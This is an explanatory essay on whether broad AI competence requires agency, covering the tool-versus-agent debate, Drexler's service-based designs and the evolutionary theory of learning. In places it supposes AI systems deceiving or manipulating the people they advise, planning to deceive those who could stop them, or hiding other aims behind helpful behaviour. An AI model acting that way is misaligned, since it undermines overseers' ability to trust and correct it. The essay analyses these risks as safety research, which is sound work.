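# Does broad task competence force open-ended judgment and agency into AI systems?

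## What is being asked, and what do breadth, judgment and agency mean?

Some AI researchers hold that a system able to do a very wide range of work must end up planning and pursuing goals. Others think that a large collection of bounded tools could cover the same work. A translation program and an automated researcher illustrate the disagreement. The translation program translates a text and stops. It may need enormous knowledge to do this well. Drexler (2019) points out in *Reframing Superintelligence* that knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering could all improve a translation, but that the task stays bounded however much the system knows. The automated researcher gets an instruction such as "find out why this battery loses capacity". Something then has to pick the experiments, notice when one goes wrong, abandon unproductive work and decide when the answer is good enough.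 This task also has a much longer horizon (the number of dependent steps, or the time, from start to finish).

Both systems have a great deal of knowledge. The dispute is over whether a system that could do nearly everything people do would have to work like the researcher, and whether it would then have aims nobody gave it.

### The 2012 exchange

Tool AI answers, predicts or recommends, and leaves action to people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for it in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the risks of machines smarter than people. His main example in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (Karnofsky, 2012) is Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores each by things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change a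 setting.

Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short procedures. Both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed body of data. The tool then reports that action, along with its likely consequences and the other high-scoring options, while the agent carries it out. Programmers can leave out the execution step wherever they can separate it from the calculation. Because this was possible in nearly all existing software, Karnofsky thought that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of general AI.

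Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that such a system might be the best design in the end, but was neither as simple nor as safe as it sounded. A Google Maps for every problem would need to understand what the user wants, model the world well enough to predict consequences, find good plans without checking every possible one, and explain the result. An agent would need most of the same machinery. Explaining the result is also hard. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could recommend a pawn move, but its reason would be a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If the builders therefore let the system choose its explanations by their predicted effect on the user, its words become one more action to optimise. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, the system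 predicts certain death, and the patient commits suicide in despair, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

Yudkowsky also disputed the claim about ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without human input. In most such cases, human advice isn't worth the effort of getting it.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were mostly arguing about different parts of the system. Karnofsky's claim is about who acts at the last step, while Yudkowsky's first objection is about everything before that step. Both can be right, because a system can model the world in detail, search through plans and still hand the result to a person. Drexler later replaced the single tool with many AI services, each of which delivers a bounded result for a given task with bounded resources and time. A coordinator, which can be a component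 or a person, splits large tasks and assigns the parts to these services.

A commenter in the online discussion *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* judged both sides "fairly wrong". Single systems had become far more general than the tool camp would have predicted, yet they were "extremely non-agentic". This surprised the commenter, who had expected so much general capability to require agency. Part of that verdict no longer holds. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes a growing number of deployed systems that persist, start actions and pursue goals. But the earlier systems are still evidence about whether breadth requires agency, because for a while they were very broad and did little except answer questions.

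### Breadth and judgment

Broad competence means performing well on many different kinds of task. If the tasks can be listed in advance, engineers can build or train something for each one, and the resulting system may be broad without being flexible at all.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) ranks systems by how broadly they generalise. Local generalisation covers new examples of a familiar task, such as sorting new pictures of cats and dogs. Broad generalisation covers situations within a domain that the system's creators could not have foreseen, and a household robot would need it to make coffee in any kitchen. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet also separates what is new to the system from what is new to both the system and its developer. Without this distinction, a program could look adaptable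 because its programmer had foreseen every case and written a rule for each. Adding more tasks to a test does not make it a test of flexibility either, because the developers know the tasks and can prepare for them.

A test of how systems handle the unforeseen needs a different design, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built one from small original video games. In *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has a handful of possible actions, but isn't told the rules or the aim. The score compares how many actions the player needs with how many people need when they first meet the same game, so blind trial and error scores badly. The foundation divides the skill into exploring, modelling the game, setting a goal, and making and carrying out a plan.

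In these games, "setting a goal" means working out the win condition that the designers fixed in advance. The foundation's paper mentions an "intrinsic drive", but a system could be very good at this without wanting anything of its own. The games require open-ended judgment, which means deciding what matters and what to do in a case that no stored rule or trained response covers.

Foster draws a similar line between executing a policy and generating one. A Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of servers in a state an engineer declared, acts all day without supervision, but a developer fixed its responses beforehand. Planning alone does not count as generating a policy either. About 25 years ago, the Remote Agent software made its own plans aboard a spacecraft, but engineers had already specified the possible states, the available actions and their effects. A current agent often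 has to find out during a task what a tool does, which observations matter and whether a step is reversible.

A language model is a fixed mathematical function once training ends, so in one sense everything it does is a trained response. Foster answers that nobody had to list the behaviours or supply a model of the particular task. That is reasonable, but it makes open-ended judgment a matter of degree. Foster does treat it as a continuum, from fixed procedures through planners to systems that work out most of their behaviour on the spot.

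### The parts of agency

Agency means choosing actions over time because of their expected effect on a goal. Definitions in the field differ so much that the same device can count as an agent under one but not another. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, collect seven. One, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which would include a thermostat. Another, from 1997, requires that the system pursue "its own agenda". Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees, including representing the environment and operating without outside control, and they set no single cut-off. On their account, a motion-sensitive light switch has almost no agency, while a sponge larva that swims toward light and finds a place to anchor has a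 little more, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room.

Five parts matter for the present dispute, and they can come apart.

A world model is information inside a system that predicts how its surroundings respond to actions. Planning means comparing the predicted results of several possible courses of action before taking one. A system can have a world model without using it to plan. It can also plan on someone else's behalf, as a doctor does when working out a treatment for a patient to carry out at home. People can even plan for aims they reject, as when a homeowner works out how a burglar would get in. These human examples do not settle whether engineers can build a strong general planner without accidentally giving it an aim.

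Karnofsky wanted to remove one part of agency, acting without approval. This depends on a system's permissions and connections as much as on anything inside it.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) separates several kinds of persistence, including resuming an unfinished task, remembering past events, keeping skills and keeping authority. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, kept skills by saving working procedures as code. Keeping authority means still holding a password or permission after the original job is over, which a program can do even if it remembers little.

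The last part, goals of its own, means aims that a system pursues across tasks or beyond what it was asked to do. A sub-goal does not qualify merely because the system came up with it. When a driverless car picks the streets to a passenger's destination, the goal still comes from the passenger, and Chai and Railton think most current AI systems are in this position. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) distinguishes goal persistence, which is continuing toward a goal despite obstacles, from preference rigidity, which is keeping the same preferences across tasks whatever each task requires. Preference rigidity comes closer to having goals of one's own, because a loyal assistant could be very persistent in pursuing someone else's goal.

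Such goals are hard to detect. Karnofsky noted that one can fit a utility function, a numerical score over outcomes, to any set of actions, so behaving as if it were maximising something proves very little about a system. Good behaviour also proves little. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with other objectives may act helpfully because doing so serves them.

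### Two kinds of training and four systems

Most of the broad systems in this dispute are first trained to predict the next word. A language model receives some text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next, and repeats this over a vast amount of text. To produce text, the model outputs a likely next piece, adds it to the text so far and predicts again. A model with only this training is called a base model.

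In reinforcement learning, a system observes a situation, acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that lead to more reward over time more likely. Nobody has to demonstrate the right action. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself. Developers also apply reinforcement learning to language models, for instance by rewarding code that passes its tests. The reward shapes the system during training, but, as Drexler insists, it does not follow that the finished system seeks reward.

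The table places four familiar systems by breadth and by the parts of agency. The entries are rough judgments.

| System | Breadth | World model and planning | Acts without approval | Persistence | Goals of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | One task | Neither | Yes | Runs for years, stores little but its setting | None; the owner sets the temperature |
| Chess engine | One game | Exact rules from its programmers; extensive search | Picks moves, with no reach beyond the game | Usually one game | None beyond the game |
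| Base model | Very wide | Extent disputed | No | None between uses | No clear sign of any |
| Coding agent | Wide, mostly through a computer | Partial model; makes and revises plans | Yes, within its permissions | Hours or days, with files and notes | The user supplies the task; anything further is disputed |

Agency does not rise steadily with breadth in these examples. The thermostat acts on its own without any breadth, and the base model is very broad but does not act. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel found a similar pattern when they scored four real systems from 0 to 5 on several scales. Waymo's driverless car got 4 for autonomy and only 2 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both got 3 for generality, but the Claude system scored one point higher on autonomy, on its power to affect its surroundings and on the complexity of the goals it could handle. The scores are the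 researchers' own judgments, and four hand-picked systems cannot establish a trend, but they suggest that agency can increase without an increase in breadth. Connecting a model to tools can change its profile even if the underlying model stays the same.

### Three senses of "force"

The claim that breadth forces agency into AI systems may mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

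The most demanding version of the claim is that no system could, as a matter of logic, be broadly competent without, say, planning. A proof from agreed definitions would establish this, and a single counterexample would refute it. But a definition can assume the conclusion. Karnofsky complained that a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, which the institute's supporters often recommended, described an artificial intelligence as something that has goals and acts on the world to achieve them, which assumes the point at issue. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count generality as one of the constituents of agency, which is harmless for their purposes but would settle part of this dispute by definition. In principle, a table that stored a good response to every possible situation would be competent without comparing any outcomes. Nobody could build such a table even for chess, so a useful proof has to assume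 limited memory, limited time or unforeseen tasks. The base model is a counterexample to the claim that breadth of any sort requires acting on the world, but not to a claim about running month-long research projects.

The second sense is pressure from the training process. Even if a system could do its tasks without planning, training might still reliably produce planning because systems that plan score better. Researchers can test this by training comparable systems on few tasks and on many, without building a planner into either, and then looking for world models and planning in the results. It would count against the claim if the most broadly trained systems did just as well using stored responses, meaning behaviour that a situation triggers without the system comparing outcomes at the time.

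Evolution by natural selection is a second process that rewards performance without specifying how to achieve it. Biologists call a species a generalist if it uses a wide range of foods or habitats and a specialist if it uses a narrow one. Flexible cognition is the learning, innovation and planning that let an individual change its behaviour to suit new conditions. If breadth favours flexible cognition, generalists should tend to show more of it. Chai and Railton argue that intelligence and agency had to evolve together, because organisms came to solve a wider range of problems by acting and then learning from the results. They grant that wired-in behaviour takes less cognitive effort and may serve an animal well in circumstances that keep recurring. Their account is plausible, but testing it requires comparisons across species.

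In the third sense, the pressure falls on builders. Broad competence might be possible without agency, but people might add agency anyway because it is profitable. The relevant evidence is commercial, and includes what companies deploy, what it costs to wait for a person's approval, and whether products that ask permission lose customers to products that don't. Yudkowsky's examples of memory allocation and high-speed trading belong here, as does the writer Gwern Branwen's later argument that agents will outcompete tools. Drexler doubts that competition gives anyone much reason to hand strategic decisions to machines. In 2012, Karnofsky responded to an earlier version of the argument, that teams racing for power would build agents whatever the danger. He replied that anyone so reckless would be unlikely to use the institute's safety theory, and that the sensible response was security measures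 to keep people from launching unsafe agents.

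## How could a set of narrow services cover a wide range of tasks?

Companies can build narrow services such as a translator, a chess engine and a program that reads X-rays. Drexler's proposal, Comprehensive AI Services, is more ambitious. He argues that a large enough collection of such services would amount to general intelligence, provided it includes services that build new ones. No single system would have to pursue goals across the whole range of tasks.

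The proposal depends on separating learning from competence. In people the two go together, since a surgeon gets better by operating. Developers can separate them by training a model, stopping the training and running copies that no longer learn. A French translation model run this way will never learn Basque, but the collection can still gain that ability if another service trains a Basque translator.

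### Tiles over a space of tasks

Drexler pictures every possible task as a point in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region of that space, as a tile covers part of a floor. A program that only recognises faces is a small tile, and one that handles most image work is a large one. The bare parts of the floor are tasks for which nobody has built a service yet.

A system made of narrow services has to send each task to a suitable one. Deep-learning systems represent things as vectors, or lists of numbers, and training gives similar things similar vectors. Training can also place two different kinds of things in the same vector space. Researchers have done this with recipes and photographs of food, so that a program can take a picture of a dish and look up the nearest recipe. Drexler suggests doing the same with tasks and services. The vector for a request would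 encode the kind of work, the subject, the form of the output and any limits on speed or size, and the system would call the service whose vector was closest.

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a task vector *t* and a service vector *s*,

cos(*t*, *s*) = (*t* · *s*) / (|*t*| |*s*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the products. The bottom divides by their lengths, so only their directions count. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they have no overlap.

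In an invented example, each vector has three entries, for images, language and medicine. A request to find a fracture in an X-ray might be (1, 0, 1). A service that sorts holiday photographs, at (1, 0, 0), scores about 0.71, and a medical translator, at (0, 1, 1), scores 0.5. A service that looks for tumours in scans, at (2, 0, 1), scores highest, at about 0.95, so the request goes to that service. Real vectors have tens to thousands of entries, and two random vectors of that size nearly always score close to zero, so a high score is unlikely to be due to chance.

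The search takes little computation. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds the 100 nearest neighbours among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds on one processor. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, used it to recommend products across billions of items and customers.

But the tumour detector may not have been trained on fractures. A service can closely match the description of a task and still do it badly, and a hospital has more to lose from a poor match than a shop does. Drexler proposes learning the vectors from records of how well each service did on each task, so that the distance between a task and a service predicts performance. This should work well where there are many records, but it will be least reliable for tasks unlike any before, which matter most here. Drexler thinks the picture of tiles would still hold if engineers found a better way to match tasks with services.

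A task that no existing service fits goes to a slower kind of service. The system might train a close match a little further. If nothing is close enough, it could call on a service that trains a new model on demand. Drexler treats this as a very broad service with a long delay, because the first use requires data and computing time. It would rely on automated research systems that search through model designs, training methods and data sets. Once these systems have produced a working service, later tasks of that kind can use it directly. The range of tasks the collection can cover therefore doesn't depend on how broad any one service is.

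### Translation and cancer research

Google's multilingual translator shows that one bounded service can cover many related tasks. As Drexler recounts, researchers trained a single network on 12 language pairs using no more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than the 278 million in the single-pair version. Its translations were reasonably close in quality to those of the best single-pair models. Inside the network, sentences with the same meaning clustered together regardless of language. The network therefore had some representation of meaning, although all it did was translate the text it was given.

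The limits in this result came from the example translations, the score that training improved and the available computing power. Nobody had to define translation formally. Drexler argues that such training narrows a system, because any effort spent on something else makes it less efficient at the task. He expects many other tasks to follow the same pattern but calls their range "an open question".

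The translation example shows clearly that a system can have knowledge without agency, but it is weaker evidence that a system can avoid open-ended judgment. When translating a pun, a translator has to choose between the joke and the literal meaning, and a dictionary can't settle that choice. A good translation service would make such decisions thousands of times a day without acting on the world or remembering a customer. Bounding a task limits how long a system acts and how much it can affect, but the task can still require plenty of open-ended judgment. Translation is also unusually easy to bound because tens of millions of paired sentences show what the job is, whereas someone investigating a failing battery has no comparable set of examples.

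Drexler considers a harder case from a paper by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in which people tell a superintelligent system to cure cancer without harming the patient. The instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments.

Drexler argues that developers have no good reason to hand all of a task like biomedical research to a single AI system. The research already consists of many jobs, including developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biological systems, comparing proposals, allocating money and managing projects. Different AI systems could do the technical and managerial jobs. People would oversee investment, experiments on living subjects and the treatment of patients most closely, because laws and institutional rules already require oversight there. Other services could describe how a research plan would affect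 people and identify plans that reviewers would probably object to.

This argument is persuasive for the individual jobs. A service rewarded in training only for proposing molecules has little reason to do something harmful, such as kidnapping people. But Drexler takes the list of jobs from existing institutions, which spent many decades working out how to divide medical research. For a new kind of problem, someone has to decide what the jobs are.

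### How often a long task meets a gap

Even with a good list, the services have to cover every step. Suppose each step has the same chance *c* of being covered by a service, independently of the others. The services then cover all *n* steps of a task with probability *c*ⁿ. The table uses an invented figure of 99% for *c*, then adds a service that covers nine out of ten of the steps the others miss.

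| Steps in the task | Chance of meeting no gap | Chance of no unfilled gap, with nine in ten filled |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

Even if services cover 99% of steps, most 100-step tasks will have at least one gap. The last column is more favorable to Drexler's view because it counts a task as failed only if a gap can't be filled. Filling nine in ten gaps cuts the uncovered share of steps from 1% to 0.1%. However, a 100-step task meets one gap on average, so a typical project would have to stop about once and wait for another service to train a new one.

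But gaps will tend to cluster rather than occur independently, because the steps of a project resemble one another. In the extreme case, 99% of tasks have a service for every step and the other 1% have none. Average coverage of familiar work is therefore a poor predictor of coverage for an unfamiliar project, where most steps may lack a service.

Gaps that nobody notices are worse. A search for the nearest service always finds one, however far away it is. The tumour detector will return an answer about the fracture, and a wrong "nothing abnormal" looks just like a right one. Engineers can set a minimum score below which the system refuses to proceed, but the tumour detector scored 0.95 and would likely pass. Noticing that a method doesn't suit the case is a large part of open-ended judgment. So is the next step, defining a good result for the service-building service to train toward.

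### Work that is hard to divide

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who discussed the proposal with Drexler several times, doubted that complex tasks can be divided so neatly. His example was writing his own critique. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations, reading and general knowledge, and which kept changing as he wrote. It is hard to see how to divide that work, because a service that understood the ideas and a service that wrote the essay would have to exchange nearly everything.

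Drexler's account of engineering design contains a partial answer. One service talks with the client about what to build, and another turns the conversation into technical requirements. A third proposes designs, simulates them, scores them against the requirements and tries again. If the simulation covers the whole design, it will show the extra load that a heavier engine puts on the wing. Decisions that depend on one another stay in one loop, and Drexler regards how finely the work is divided as a matter of convenience. The loop does plan, but its output is a proposal.

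Services therefore become broader wherever the work is tightly coupled. Ngo thought they would become much broader, since people use most of the same mental faculties for nearly everything they do. If many services need similar faculties, merging them may be more efficient, and a merged system that learns new tasks quickly starts to resemble the general system that services were meant to make unnecessary. Ngo seems right that services would broaden. But merging services adds abilities without adding goals, so it would take another argument to show that the result would be an agent with goals of its own.

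Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, raised a related objection in a summary of Drexler's report. End-to-end training adjusts a whole system at once to improve the final result, instead of building separate parts for separate jobs. This approach had beaten more structured designs in computer vision and language, and seemed to be doing the same in robotics. Shah therefore expected collections of services to come first, and a single system to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one.

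Drexler replied by email that the single system is appealing because of "an illusion of simplicity", created by hiding the machinery in an opaque box. A system that runs a chemical company has to deal with chemistry and accounts whether or not outsiders can see the divisions. Shah agreed with this point but still predicted that, given enough data, computing power and model capacity, integrated systems would gradually replace modular ones at any particular task. He also thought it reasonable to expect these integrated systems to specialise in bounded tasks rather than search broadly for long-term plans, though he worried that training might produce an internal goal-seeking process anyway. By the end, he and Drexler differed mainly over whether the parts would stay separate, and were closer on whether the result would have long-term aims.

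Drexler's best machine-learning example fits both his view and Ngo's. A translation system from 2017 contained thousands of small networks, called experts, and a component that chose several of them for each fragment of a sentence. The experts all had the same design and nobody assigned them subjects, but during training they came to specialise in different points of grammar and meaning. Drexler takes this as a sign that specialisation helps even in a task that looks indivisible. But the experts and the component that chose among them were trained together, as one system. Ngo accepted modules of that kind but objected to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module does, because he expected systems built that way to perform worse than systems that learned their own divisions.

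Some designs fall between fully separate services and a single general system. A commenter on Shah's summary imagined a text classifier, a keyboard auto-correct and a translator that all draw on one language service and send their errors back to improve it. Shah thought the main problem was that people would find it harder and harder to read what the services passed to each other. Much of the safety case for separate services depends on people being able to read those exchanges.

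Drexler has since acknowledged that language models show how one system can have a broad range of abilities. He also acknowledged that this considerably weakens his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build, though it does not quite defeat it.

### Who splits the task?

The matching procedure begins with a description of a task, but a description such as "Find out why this battery loses capacity" doesn't list the subtasks, which depend on the cause. If the trouble lies in the electrolyte, the work consists of chemical analyses. If it lies in the factory, somebody has to compare batches and inspect machines. If the measuring equipment is faulty, it makes sense to test it first, and most of the other work is unnecessary. The coordinator has to divide the work before anyone knows the cause, then change the division as results come in. A similarity score can't do this,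 because there is nothing to compare until somebody has named the subtasks.

Drexler treats coordination as one more service. Running a chemical plant takes knowledge that overlaps only a little with organic chemistry, so a coordinating service need not contain all the knowledge in the services it coordinates. He also recommends having several systems propose alternatives while others criticise them, which would keep a project from depending on one coordinator's first proposal.

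Both suggestions are sensible, but neither removes the difficulty. Engineers could divide the coordinator into a service that proposes ways to split a task, another that criticises them and a third that keeps the schedule, but something would still have to decide when the critic is right. However many times engineers repeat the division, that decision falls to a procedure fixed in advance, a person, or a component that can judge a new case. A fixed procedure is fine for work that repeats. For unfamiliar work, the design removes little of the judgment required and moves the rest into the coordinator or back to people.

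Ngo expected the coordinator to be the hardest component to keep bounded. It would need a broad understanding of the world, a strong ability to plan, and enough time to carry out complicated plans. If it also had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to reach them. Coordinating a project requires judgment, planning and persistence, but a coordinator can use all three to serve someone else's goal. There is no obvious reason the job would require an aim that lasts beyond the project, although training a system to coordinate well might conceivably instil one.

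Soares objected in 2022 that either the separate services fail to capture what is central to intelligence and don't matter, or one of them contains enough general intelligence to bring back the whole problem of making an AI pursue what its developers intend. The battery example supports part of this objection, because some component or person does need general judgment. Soares states the rest as an expectation and does not argue in that piece that a component with general judgment would have dangerous aims.

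The writer Wei Dai raised a more practical worry in a comment on Shah's summary, asking why someone couldn't connect a service that makes plans to one that executes them and give the pair access to the Internet. Shah replied that nobody would have trained the pair together toward one long-term goal, that its aim would depend on each request, and that people could inspect the plan before it ran. Dai also asked about a planning service told to cure cancer, whose plan might include deceiving the people who could stop it. Shah conceded that a harmful sub-goal could appear in the plan even if the service itself had no such goal. He wrote that this felt easier to deal with, but that he couldn't really say why.

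One reason may be that people can read a written plan and refuse it. That only helps as long as somebody reads the plan, and Dai imagined a builder who had removed that step to save time. If good planning and execution services both exist, the next builder can easily add the agency that an earlier one left out.

### Narrow roles for broad systems

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* faults the 2019 report for neglecting foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The report could leave readers thinking that each job in the economy would get a separate model, trained from scratch.

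Drexler's later "open agency" model no longer depends on narrow components. "Agency" here means an organisation, as in a government agency. People give a goal to several generative models, which produce different plans. Other models compare the plans and look for faults, and people use these assessments to choose. Most proposals are discarded. Task-focused agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and schedules, while separate systems monitor the results so that the plan can change. Drexler intends this approach for large projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug. He accepts the use of a single agent for tasks such as driving a car or playing a board game.

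Drexler's account describes roles and leaves open what fills them. He writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and very capable general models could fill every role. This answers several of the objections. Services that need the same abilities can share a model, as Ngo thought efficiency would require. The account also allows Soares's component with general intelligence, as long as it only proposes plans or only criticises them.

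In an open agency, the components may also be as broad as anyone can make them, and only their jobs are narrow, whereas the tiling picture allowed narrow components to form a broad collection. Drexler is then defending the claim that very broad systems, with plenty of judgment, need not combine planning, deciding and acting in one agent with its own long-term aims. This is easier to defend than the claim that narrow systems can cover everything, but in making it he concedes much of what his opponents have said about competence.

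*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's 2026 restatement, keeps this structure and applies it to superintelligent systems. AI systems generate competing plans, and people choose among them with the help of AI advisers that point out problems and trade-offs. Specialised systems then do bounded pieces of the work. Drexler argues that finishing an assignment on time and within budget is not an open-ended objective, so it gives a system no standing reason to gather resources or protect itself. He compares this to a space programme, which can get spacecraft to the Moon even though no single person understands everything and no unified agent is in control.

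The comparison is good evidence that an organisation can do things far beyond any of its members, but weaker evidence that those members need little judgment. A space programme employs thousands of engineers who can notice something odd and ring a colleague in another department, whether or not that is in their job description.

The person choosing among the plans also needs judgment and will often depend on the advisers for it, which brings back Yudkowsky's worry about explanations chosen for their effect on the user. In the 2019 report, Drexler proposes that developers score advice only by the expected result given that the client follows the plan. If they instead scored the result that actually follows, an adviser's expected score would be the chance that the client accepts the plan multiplied by the value of carrying it out, and the adviser could raise it through persuasion alone. Under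 Drexler's rule, the chance of acceptance no longer affects the score, so the adviser gains nothing by manipulating the client.

That removes one incentive to mislead, if developers can estimate the results of plans that nobody carries out. The advice can still be wrong or leave out a consequence the client would have cared about. Drexler also expects some trouble from competition for customers, which may lead developers to produce advisers whose advice is appealing but bad.

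## When does evolution favour learning and planning over fixed responses?

A collection of narrow services resembles an animal with many instincts. Each instinct suits one kind of situation, and a cue in the surroundings has to trigger the right one. Biologists have worked out in some detail when natural selection should produce animals like this and when it should produce ones that learn or plan. Their theory helps show whether breadth alone is enough to favour flexible thought.

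The most general answer is the environmental complexity thesis. In the chapter *Naturalism and teleology* (2012, first published in 1996), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposes that the function of cognition is to let an agent "deal with environmental complexity". The thesis seems to predict that an animal that eats many foods in many habitats needs more cognition than one that lives on a single plant, because it meets more kinds of situation.

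The environmental complexity thesis doesn't predict what kind of cognition will evolve. A review in Times Higher Education noted that it doesn't depend on any particular theory of how the mental machinery works. Lyon (2017), in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*, even applies it to bacteria. Microbiologists treat the number of signalling proteins in a bacterium's genome as a sign of how complex its surroundings are, which suggests that a lineage can meet extra complexity with extra sensors and responses. Finding out when learning or planning would do better requires more specific models.

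### Five ways to cope with varied conditions

A lineage can rely on one design that does tolerably well everywhere. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, give the example of poison, which protects an animal whether or not it has noticed a predator. But the animal has to keep making poison even when there are no predators around.

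A set of fixed responses takes fewer resources than learning and planning if the animal can tell its situations apart. Many fish have a neuron, the Mauthner cell, that helps trigger a very fast escape. The fish doesn't have to learn the response or consider alternatives.

Bet-hedging means producing varied offspring so that some will suit whatever conditions arrive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a desert seed leaves four seeds if it sprouts in a wet year and none if it sprouts in a dry one, while a dormant seed survives either way. Wet and dry years are equally common, and nothing in the soil indicates which is coming. A plant whose seeds all sprout leaves the most seeds on average, but its line dies out in the first dry year. If half the seeds sprout, the line multiplies by 2.5 in a wet year and by 0.5 in a dry one, so it grows by a quarter over one wet and one dry year, even though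 no single seed is flexible. The review *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development* describes semi-arid regions where rain is so sporadic that water today is a poor guide to water later, and where theory predicts this kind of strategy.

The other two ways are individual learning and planning. The philosopher Daniel Dennett placed them in a sequence, which Godfrey-Smith (2018) examines and extends in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*. The responses of creatures at the bottom level change only through natural selection. Creatures at the next level try actions and repeat the ones that worked, and those above them test actions internally and discard the bad ones before acting. At Dennett's top level, individuals also learn from others, especially through language.

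Godfrey-Smith considers a further stage between the first two, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. This simple kind of learning is extremely widespread and doesn't require a large brain, since a nematode worm with 302 neurons can do it. Trial-and-error learning seems to be rarer. By the time of the 2013 survey he uses, researchers had shown it in bees, crabs and crickets but not in spiders or millipedes, though he warns that a failed or missing experiment is weak evidence that an animal can't learn.

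### When experience is worth following

In 1991 the behavioural ecologist David Stephens refined the common view that learning is for changing environments by showing that the timing of the change matters. *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994) summarises his conclusion: learning helps with events that change between generations but are regular within one. If conditions stay the same from one generation to the next, natural selection can build in the right response and the animal has nothing to learn. Learning also doesn't help if conditions change so erratically that past experience can't predict them.

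| | Regular within a lifetime | Erratic within a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| **Same from one generation to the next** | Fixed response | Fixed response to whatever is usual |
| **Different from one generation to the next** | Learning | Tolerant design or bet-hedging |

Whether learning beats a fixed response depends on how reliably experience indicates the better action and how often the same action is better. Suppose one of two possible actions is the better choice in a fraction *f* of cases. An animal born preferring that action is right with frequency *f*, while an animal that follows its experience is right with frequency *r*. Learning is better only when *r* is greater than *f*, even before counting its other disadvantages. If experience is right 80% of the time, learning is much better than a fixed preference that is right 50% of the time, but worse than one that is right 90% of the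 time.

Aimee Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, used selection on fruit flies to study how learning evolves. Dunlap's doctoral thesis, Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, describes a 30-generation experiment that varied how reliable the flies' experience was and how consistently the same action was best. Together, these two variables determined whether learning evolved, as the theory had predicted. This is much better evidence than a comparison of wild species, because the experimenter chose the pattern of change and didn't have to guess at past conditions.

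A second experiment in the thesis varied the reliability of smells and colours separately. After 40 generations, flies learned better about whichever cue had been reliable in the environment where they evolved. Selection for learning can therefore produce an animal that learns readily about one kind of cue rather than an all-purpose learner.

Results from flies also depart from the simple version of the theory. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, found that learning evolved even when the same material was always the best place to lay eggs. This may be because an inborn preference takes many generations to become strong, and a fly that learns quickly can make the right choice in the meantime. If so, Stephens's model would describe a population's eventual state more accurately than its evolution toward that state.

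Learning has drawbacks besides mistakes. The New York Times (2014) reported that flies bred to learn fast lived 15% shorter lives than average, even with plenty of food. Brian Hollis and Tadeusz Kawecki suspected that males benefit from fast learning because it helps them recognise receptive females. Forced monogamy would remove that benefit but not the drawbacks.

Stephens's condition does not depend on breadth. A beetle that eats thirty plants could inherit all thirty preferences if the same plants were good to eat in every generation, while a beetle that eats only two might need to learn if the poisonous one changed each year. *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019) points out that "change" is defined differently in different models, and this makes the theory harder to apply to wild species.

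### What a growing repertoire costs

Breadth could favour learning in another way, by making a set of fixed responses expensive. Consider an illustrative case in which an animal faces *k* kinds of situation. A fixed response to each costs *m* to build and maintain, so a full set costs *km*. A learner pays *c* for its brain and for the time it spends practising. If both always end up with the right response, the learner does better when

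*km* > *c*

With *m* = 1 and *c* = 10, fixed responses impose a smaller burden than learning for up to nine situations, and a larger one from eleven upwards. This is the best simple argument that breadth favours flexibility. It depends on the learner's burden staying at 10 however many situations there are, and on its experience being reliable.

Now let the learner's experience be right only a fraction *r* of the time, and let *L* be what it would lose over a lifetime by always responding wrongly. The learner then wins when

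*km* > *c* + (1 − *r*)*L*

Take 20 situations and set *L* at 50, while the fixed responses still work perfectly.

| How often experience is right | Cost of 20 fixed responses | Cost of learning | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 10 | Learning |
| 90% | 20 | 15 | Learning |
| 80% | 20 | 20 | Equal |
| 70% | 20 | 25 | Fixed responses |

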